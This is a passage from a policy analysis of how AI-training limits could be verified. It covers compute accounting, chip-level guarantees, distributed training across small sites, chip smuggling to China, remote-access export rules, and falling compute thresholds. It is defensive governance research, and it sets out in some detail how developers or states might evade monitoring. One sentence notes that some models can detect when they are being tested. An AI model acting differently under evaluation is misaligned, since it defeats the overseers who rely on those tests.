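A verifier could ask the owner to account for how the chips were used, instead of guessing from outside. The owner would log all the work in the data centre and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million of them, or 8%, so to rule out such a run, the owner would have to account for at least 92% of the chip-hours. A run of 10²⁵ takes 0.8%, so the owner would have to account for more than 99%, and for a run of 10²⁴, more than 99.9%. At these lower limits, repairs and idle time alone might exceed the share that can go unaccounted for, unless the verifier could confirm that idle chips were idle.

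The log could be false, so the verifier has to repeat a small part of the work and compare the results. Suppose the owner divides the year's work into equal pieces and disguises a run of 10²⁵ operations as 0.8% of them. A verifier who repeats about 375 pieces, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of picking at least one false one. For the same chance, the verifier would need to repeat only 37 pieces for a run of 10²⁶ operations and about 3,800 for a run of 10²⁴. These figures assume that repeating a false piece always exposes it and that no work takes place outside the log.

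Before learning which pieces of the log the verifier has chosen, the owner issues a cryptographic commitment for each piece, which is a short string of characters computed from the data. The string doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if the owner later changed them. The owner then hands over the chosen pieces, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the work without showing the data to either side.

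No such computer exists yet on the necessary scale. Scher and Thiergart call the requirement "a tall order", since a rival state would have to trust the machine's reports and the owner would have to trust that it wasn't leaking information. Harack and colleagues propose that the states build and guard a neutral data centre together. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a version that states could add to existing data centres. It would record each pass of data through a model, along with the time and the hardware used, and would repeat selected work on several kinds of trusted machine in case one was compromised.

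To check that the log is complete, the verifier needs to monitor the network independently. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices which copy the traffic between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the site, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. But most of the evidence of training would be in the traffic between chips inside the building, which is far heavier and correspondingly harder to tap.

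A blunter solution is to make training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Answers to customers are mostly text, so a connection of one megabyte a second could carry more than 150,000 words a second. But a full set of corrections for Llama 3.1's 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 810 gigabytes. The same connection would take over nine days to send it once, and a training run may need to exchange corrections many thousands of times.

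Scher and Thiergart think owners could limit the traffic between groups of chips with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors could check these limits without seeing any code. Ansari considers limits on cluster size near-term if they are outside the chip and speculative if they are built into it. Better distributed training methods reduce the traffic between groups and so weaken the limits. Even without those methods, a single group of 128 H100s could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months, so the treaty would require smaller groups or further checks.

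None of this applies to undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how this gap could matter even if the secret site is small. A developer could do forbidden research on a few hidden chips and then use the results in a permitted training run at a monitored data centre. The log of that run could be perfectly accurate even though the run relied on forbidden research.

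### Checks built into chips

If a chip could keep a trustworthy record of its own work, inspectors would need to see much less. The H100 already has counters that track the operations it performs. Ansari considers them an inexpensive basis for domestic reporting but weak evidence against someone determined to cheat, because engineers designed them to find faults and software can interfere with them.

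Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more secure design called flexHEG. A second processor would sit between the AI chip and everything else, and would monitor all the data and instructions going in or out. Both would be in a sealed enclosure. The second processor could combine its records with those of other chips and certify, for example, that a model had taken fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. Governments could also program it to block a run above the limit. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it used to sign its statements, and it might destroy the chip as well.

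Each government would have to trust a device that its rival might have helped build. Petrie and colleagues would therefore publish the whole design and let both sides take samples apart. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about adding new mechanisms to the AI chip itself, because nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They prefer separate devices in the networking equipment. These don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could make them together or inspect them more easily.

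No enclosure around a chip will keep out a state with a good semiconductor laboratory forever, but Ansari argues that it doesn't have to. Opening and rewiring a chip is slow and expensive, and a state that wanted to cheat with thousands of chips would have to do it thousands of times without leaving traces for inspectors to find. He worries more about a weakness that someone introduces during design or manufacturing, since every chip in the production run would have it.

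Estimates of how long this would take differ, partly because they refer to different devices. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months of concentrated work, while new mechanisms on the chip would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. They judge that states can't verify rules about data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. This judgement rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency.

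Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one form of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and his co-authors say very high physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use. The total of five and a half to eight years is more than half of a ten-year pause.

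Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that those most needed for an international treaty are the least mature. Records from cloud providers and physical inspections are available now, but secure counters and proof that a training run went as declared still require research. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the methods they reviewed need years of work, but they are more hopeful about an early agreement because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. Foreign inspectors with physical access to a government's machines can check them and read the code without relying on a sealed processor, but a government that refuses this access will have to wait for the technology or, as Barnett suggests, switch the chips off.

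Even a perfect device would cover only the chips fitted with it. Petrie and his co-authors expect that some determined groups will always have access to other chips, so flexHEG will govern only the models that take the most compute to train. For smaller runs, governments would still depend on inspectors, informants and spies.

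## Whether training can move out of a regulator's reach

Satellites, power records and inspections work best against a single large building full of chips. A developer trying to escape a limit might instead spread its training over many small sites, buy chips it isn't supposed to have, or rent chips in another country. The evidence about small sites comes from public experiments and a simulation. The evidence about smuggled and rented chips comes from the United States' attempt, since October 2022, to keep its most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies.

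### Many small sites

The chips in an ordinary training run exchange so many corrections to the weights that developers put the chips in one building with very fast connections. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. The sites periodically average their changes, and each continues from the result. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that recent methods often cut the traffic between copies by a factor of up to 500, which may be enough for ordinary internet connections to carry it.

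Companies at the frontier have an innocent reason to spread their training across sites, because one place can't always supply enough electricity. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Spreading training this way hides very little, because each site is still large. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites a design that would link 23 data centres drawing 10 GW in total, or more than 400 MW each.

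A training run over the internet can also use chips that strangers contribute, with nobody in charge. Kryś and colleagues call this decentralised training. It would be harder to regulate, because an authority that found the run might have nobody to hold responsible and no central point from which to shut it down. In 2025 every such project still relied on some central coordination.

The largest published run using these low-traffic methods is Covenant-72B, from 2026. It has 72.7 billion weights, and Rahman reports that it matched Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, after training on substantially less text. The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about half of MIRI's ceiling and a two-hundredth of the American threshold. By Fithian's estimate, Astra took at least 800 times as much compute.

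Rahman, who works at MIRI, used a simulator to test whether a rich developer could break MIRI's own draft treaty using sites too small to need registering. He estimates that the hardware would cost from millions of dollars for the lowest proposed limit to billions for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The upper end of that range is far beyond anything developers have tried. The experiments behind the simulator's main formulas used models with at most 16 billion weights, and at most 16 copies. Rahman extends the results to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times more copies. He thinks the finding that distributed runs can cross the thresholds is robust, but that the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP are very uncertain. He also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of different tokens to train on, more than anyone has assembled from the open web.

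Spreading a run over many sites also produces a worse model. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and because each site has little memory, the developer ends up training a small model for too long when a larger one would have learned more. In the cheapest arrangement that Rahman finds for 10²⁶ FLOP, the chips actually perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model is only as good as one from an ordinary run of about 2 × 10²⁵. California's law doesn't cover an ordinary run of that size, so the developer would have spent billions of dollars evading the law to get a model that it could have trained openly in one building.

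Rahman thinks this measure of quality is too harsh on models that are only moderately overtrained, since developers often overtrain on purpose to make a model cheaper to run. A developer could also pay more for a better result. Even so, his claim that distributed training could match current frontier models looks too strong, because 2 × 10²⁵ is about what it took to train OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The loss of quality is slight at MIRI's ceiling, so distributed training is a threat mainly to low limits.

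The simulator gives the developer up to two years. While the field is moving fast, a run that long makes no sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods will finish with a better model. The longest worthwhile run lasts about

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

years, where the three terms are the yearly growth rates (continuously compounded) of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed all three as much as Rahman expects, it would be about two years. A halt would therefore give a secret developer more time, but it would give the investigators more time too, and many sites to find.

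Rahman rates countermeasures separately for private groups and for states. Against private groups, he gives high ratings to whistle-blower rewards and to a chip registry that can confirm where the chips are. Distributed training is especially vulnerable to both measures because it needs more chips than ordinary training, and more people to install and maintain them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistle-blowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that has passed the Senate, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling.

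MIRI has also changed its draft treaty. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that owners would have to register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), as well as any cluster faster than 16 H100s. Memory matters because it limits how large a model a site can train. According to the post, the change nearly doubles an evader's costs. Rahman's later paper estimates that costs rise by roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

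Ordinary detective work would also help. Auditors can look for large hardware purchases that a company can't explain, and inspectors who find one site may find evidence there of the others. There is a precedent for this kind of inspection in the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, under which each country made up to 18 short-notice visits a year to the other's nuclear facilities.

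MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such a network secret. This is believable for a company, but Rahman is less confident about states. He rates no measure above medium against them, and he rates whistle-blowing low.

### Chips sold despite the controls

Distributed training changes how chips are connected, but it doesn't reduce the number a developer needs. The American attempt to keep chips out of China is the closest thing to a real test of whether a government can control them.

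Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and press investigations contain evidence of nearly 300,000. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, which is why the range is so wide.

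Other evidence also points to chip smuggling but does not settle the number. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap may reflect more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, or it may reflect poor record-keeping.

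A correction in Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 660,000 would be roughly 3% of the world's supply. A developer that could gather all of these chips would have enough for 22 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each taking 100 days. The ban has still had an effect, if Fithian is right that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. It seems possible to limit a rival's total hardware without keeping the rival below any particular training threshold.

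In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips in servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to Fortune (2026), the authorities arrested Liaw and one of the others, the third remained a fugitive, and prosecutors did not accuse Supermicro itself. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) calls the case the highest-profile American crackdown of its kind. If a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips, more than a developer needs for a 100-day run at California's threshold. A conviction might deter other executives, but it would not recover the servers.

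The US government also came close to letting China buy more chips legally than smugglers had supplied. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped its H200 shipments to China. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so these licences covered more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, and better customs enforcement can't stop exports that the government decides to allow.

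### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, grew out of a Chinese gaming business in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg reports that The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites.

US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 into whether Megaspeed had broken export controls. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal case. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that the takeover came after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the Commerce Department, whose spokesman said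 the department had followed proper procedure.

The investigation became a public scandal in October 2026. The *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed that a former Megaspeed executive who had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China rejects the allegation. Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. On 23 November, the day he returned, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything that US export rules cover, and the department will normally refuse it.

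The listing came about two years after the investigation began, long enough for seven 100-day training runs. The listing makes new chips and spare parts harder for Megaspeed to get, but the company keeps the chips it already has.

No one has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. The department acted because of a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. A regulator that can act on a risk doesn't have to wait for a trial, but it will sometimes punish a company that has done nothing wrong. Alibaba says that its Singapore subsidiary, one of the seven, never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

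On 1 December, Huang spent nearly 12 hours answering lawmakers' questions in private. Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had accepted that some Nvidia chips ended up in China. Huang maintained in writing that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* points out that export law treats wilful avoidance as knowledge, so a seller can't protect itself by deliberately not asking.

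### Chips rented abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent time on them in a neighbouring country. The export rules controlled what crossed a border, and rented chips don't cross one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

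The bureau released an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the centre provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold for significant computing power equals about 750 H100s.

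At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would reach MIRI's ceiling in under six weeks and the EU's threshold in a little over a year, but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. So the rule should make it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips without a licence, while still allowing smaller models. The rule counts "linked data centres" together. Otherwise, developers could spread training across several sites that are each below the threshold. Morrison Foerster calls the method of adding them up a key issue for public comment.

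The rule regulates access to chips, mostly regardless of how the customer uses them. For example, a Chinese company that rents 800 chips to answer customers' questions triggers the licence requirement, but one that rents 700 to train a model does not. The exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission to start providing the restricted access with chips it installed earlier. Exporters are expected to keep records of how the centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also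 requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

A foreign data centre that ignored all this would mainly risk losing its supply of new American chips. That is a serious threat to a company that has to keep up with its competitors, but less so if it already has all the chips it wants. The centre's own government also matters a lot. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which officials could then compare with what the centres say about their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* observes that the US government can't know how Chinese companies use rented chips without checks on customers.

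Nvidia told data centres in November that at least 51% of their business must come from companies that aren't Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A percentage limit is a poor way to limit training, because the largest data centres could still rent very large numbers of chips to Chinese customers.

The interim rule may also face a challenge in court. The bureau had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control rented computing. WilmerHale says the bureau now seems to be claiming such powers through the rule, without the bill. The bureau holds that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited these rentals. Morrison Foerster considers its claims about past deals contestable, and a data centre that relied on the earlier advice would have good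 reason to contest them.

### Knowing where a chip is

Smugglers depend on the seller not knowing where the chips are after delivery. Location verification would let a government check where a chip is without sending anyone to look. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret cryptographic key it holds and sends back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

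Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and a signal has to go from a server to a chip and back, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond it takes to answer. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Using servers in several places can narrow down where the chip is.

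If a chip doesn't respond to a location check, the government learns that something may be wrong but not where the chip has gone. This is still useful when thousands of chips stop responding at once. Rahman thinks location verification would rule out distributed training if manufacturers built it into enough chips, but he notes that many chips already in use lack the necessary firmware and would remain outside the system until they are retired. The method also can't detect illegal rentals, because a rented chip stays where it is supposed to be.

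The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia announced on 30 November, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. That announcement makes the industry's technical objection harder to believe, although software may be easier to defeat than a mechanism inside the chip.

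The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe the updated version as permanent. The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, so the administration could apparently keep licensing it, though The Business Times reports that the bill would also let Congress block licences. The bill would also limit remote access, which would give the interim rule a stronger legal basis. A third bill, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

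By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill, according to people who spoke to Eastland anonymously. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, had consented the day before. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text. The three measures stand a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. However, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the previous year's bill.

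### From an export ban to a limit on training

Under the export ban, the United States tries to keep chips out of China, whose government doesn't share that aim. A company in Shenzhen that buys smuggled chips has little reason to hide them from the Chinese police, and American investigators can't search its data centre. If both governments backed a limit on training, the company would have to hide a forbidden run from its own authorities, its electricity supplier and its staff. Perhaps a third of China's computing power arrived illegally, but that is poor evidence that a third of it would escape a joint limit.

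An export ban is also easier to break than a training limit. Every smuggled chip breaches the ban, but breaching a training limit requires gathering enough chips and running them together for months. At 10²⁶ FLOP, this takes tens of thousands of chips, and most buyers of smuggled hardware probably have far fewer. At MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the difference nearly disappears. In the marketplaces that CNAS searched, server listings that stated their stock offered around 1,200 chips on average, four times as many as a developer needs to reach that ceiling in 100 days.

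The smuggling record is more worrying for the census of chips that any agreement would have to start with. The high and low ends of Epoch AI's estimate differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents. China's government could probably narrow the range considerably by questioning the owners, but the United States would then have to trust China's count or send inspectors to check it.

The American cases also involve businesses, so they provide very little evidence about whether anyone would catch a government that signed an agreement and then secretly trained a model on its own chips.

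Finally, an export ban gives the country it targets a reason to build its own chips. The strongest argument against the ban, according to The Business Times, is that it gives the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve. A limit backed by both the United States and China would also cover Huawei's chips, but as their number grew, the United States could learn less from its own companies' sales records and would have to rely more on Chinese officials to say how many exist.

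## Whether a compute limit goes on limiting capability

A developer can keep to a limit on training compute and still produce a dangerous model if methods have improved enough since legislators set the limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calculates from OpenAI's models that the compute needed to reach a given MMLU score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

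Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although Ho suspects much of it comes from better training data. Developers now filter web text more carefully and buy or generate examples of the tasks they want a model to learn.

### How fast the requirement falls

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. They left out post-training, which has since become much more important. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar figure of 3.2-fold, which researchers derived from the falling price of running open-weight models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

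Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They combined results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

capability = a × ln(training compute) + b

where a is how much a developer gains by scaling up and b is the quality of its methods. To estimate a, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The weak point is a, which they had to estimate from only twelve models. Meta's Llama 2 models alone would give fourfold, and its Llama 3.1 models twentyfold.

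Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured its slope. The median fall in required compute was 16-fold a year, and an average that he weighted by judgement was about 60-fold. The method is very noisy, with results for individual levels ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold. At one level, Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared about a week after Grok 3 with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, but methods had not improved tenfold in that week. One critic called the method unreliable but agreed that threefold a year was too low. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold.

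The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly other developers can reproduce a capability that someone already has. Those developers know the capability is possible, may have read about the methods, and can train on the stronger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models that had learned from stronger ones. Catch-up is the relevant measure for a law such as the FRONTIER Act, under which some company will train the stronger model first. Under a worldwide halt, nobody would have a model beyond today's best to learn from, so the lower estimates are probably a better guide to how soon someone could build one.

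If the compute needed falls k-fold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today takes 10²⁵ after ln 10 / ln k years.

| Yearly fall (k) | What the estimate covers | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Frontier models, excluding those known to have learned from stronger ones | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | Catch-up, 2023–2025, median | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
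| 60 | Catch-up, 2023–2025, weighted average | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Ho guesses tenfold, which would take one zero off the requirement every year, but he thinks anything from 2 to 50 is plausible.

Even the slowest of these rates, threefold a year, would reduce the compute requirement by a factor of 59,000 over a ten-year halt. If Astra took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, someone could then train its equal with 8.5 × 10²¹, which is about eight months' work for a single H100. The trend may well not last that long, particularly if a halt drove away most of the money and researchers, but the possibility that it could is why MIRI doesn't trust a limit on compute alone.

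### Other ways to need less training

A developer can also save compute by distillation, training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators assume a saving of up to tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model. Post-training can save a similar amount. Ho, in a survey of the evidence, puts the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

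Reasoning models also move some of the computation from training to inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times more compute for inference usually needs only about a hundredth of the training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then match one trained with 10²⁶, at a much higher price per answer. A company with millions of customers couldn't afford that, but a criminal might need only a few answers. Scher cites a study in which AI models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Even at a hundred times that price, an attack would cost only $2,400.

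According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the existing threshold regimes imposes any duties on inference. Barnett points out that if a dangerous task takes a lot of inference, only large clusters can do it, and governments may already be monitoring those. Such monitoring would protect against an attack that needs thousands of chips, but not against one that costs $2,400.

(These savings overlap with the yearly estimates, so it would be wrong to multiply them all together. Scher's figures already include gains from distillation and reasoning.)

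A strong model can fall well below the legal thresholds. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. This estimate multiplies the 37 billion weights the model uses for each token by the 14.8 trillion tokens it learned from, and then by six. Llama 3.1, which Meta had released five months earlier, took nearly twelve times as much compute, and both were among the best open-weight models of their time. Meta may have used more compute than it needed, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much methods improved in those months.

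DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp followed in September 2025, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. It scored 66 on an index of ten benchmarks, while GPT-4, which took about five times as much compute to train, scored 22. These cases show that thresholds can miss strong models, but not that any model below the thresholds has yet been catastrophically dangerous.

### Moving the threshold

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ has to come down to 10²⁴ in about two and a half years to keep covering that capability. An evader would then need about 290 H100s for 100 days instead of 29,000, and satellites would no longer be much help. Four of the draft agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* set a ceiling on training, and these ceilings already differ by more than that, from MIRI's 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ in two others. At sixfold a year, the gap between them is less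 than four years of progress. Any agreement would therefore need a procedure for revising its ceiling, and the parties would have to accept inspections of smaller sites each time they lowered it.

In 2024 Dean Ball argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that thresholds work against the industry's incentives. A law can impose stricter rules on banks above a certain size because banks still want to grow. AI developers, however, already want to cut their compute costs, and a threshold gives them another reason. If the government raises the threshold to follow the frontier, smaller firms soon reach the same capabilities without supervision. If it leaves the threshold alone, cheaper computing gradually brings much of the industry under the rules.

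A threshold in dollars has the same problem. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 1.3 times a year. Together with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this cuts the cost of training a model of a given capability to about a quarter each year. The AI Kill Switch Act sets its trigger at a training cost of $100 million. At that rate, a model equal to one that cost $100 million would cost about $110,000 to train five years later.

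Capability tests measure what a model can do, so they avoid this drift, but they come too late to be the first filter that Heim and Koessler want. To address this, a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model likely to match the benchmark performance of one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This definition would have kept the threshold at the same level of capability as methods improved, but developers would have had to predict their models' benchmark results, and the final bill dropped it.

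An authority couldn't easily make the prediction for them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so no single conversion rate from compute to capability would suit them all. If the authority tested finished models instead, it would have to test a great many small ones, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

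### Restricting research

The remaining reply is to slow the improvement in methods. A limit on compute does this only partly, because many useful experiments are small. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, about half of which could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. The original experiments on the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 could repeat in little more than a day.

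Barnett counts only the experiments that researchers published, so he misses failed attempts and most of the work inside closed companies. The compute used to develop a typical innovation is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the median (excluding innovations that need almost no compute) would reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028, and MIRI's ceiling would then start to slow research as well as training.

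MIRI's treaty would ban much of this research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing it. He thinks whistle-blowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects. Known AI companies would have auditors on site, as American nuclear plants have had since 1978. Software would scan the companies' code and report only suspected breaches. Researchers would register their plans in advance, making it harder to claim later that a breach was an honest mistake. Testers could also look for permitted models that are much better than expected from their compute and known methods, since that would probably mean someone had been doing banned research.

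To keep secret discoveries out of permitted training runs, Scher would have inspectors review the training code at monitored data centres and reject any relevant method that was unknown before the agreement. This would not help if a secret laboratory had enough hidden chips to train models itself.

The treaty could also offer rewards, such as help for AI researchers who would lose their jobs because of it. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which gave civilian work to former Soviet weapons scientists.

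Scher thinks that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and he guesses that a ban would cut the effort spent on such research to between 1% and 10% of its present level. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a sixfold yearly improvement would become 1.2-fold, and the compute requirement would take 13 years to fall tenfold instead of 1.3. A ban on research could therefore be very useful even if a good deal of research continued, whereas a single breach of a limit on training might produce the dangerous model. However, the assumption that progress would slow in proportion to effort is crude, and a criminal ban would not deter a government from running its own secret programme. Scher also warns that officials could use the same monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

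### If AI systems do the research

Most of these checks work because research needs people, whom inspectors can interview and who may disclose the work. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs little besides chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher proposes that verifiers then screen what people ask models to do, or restrict chips to running approved models. Either measure works only on chips the verifiers know about, and running a model takes so few chips that the verifiers would have to find almost all of them. Monitoring software does have the small advantage of raising fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists.

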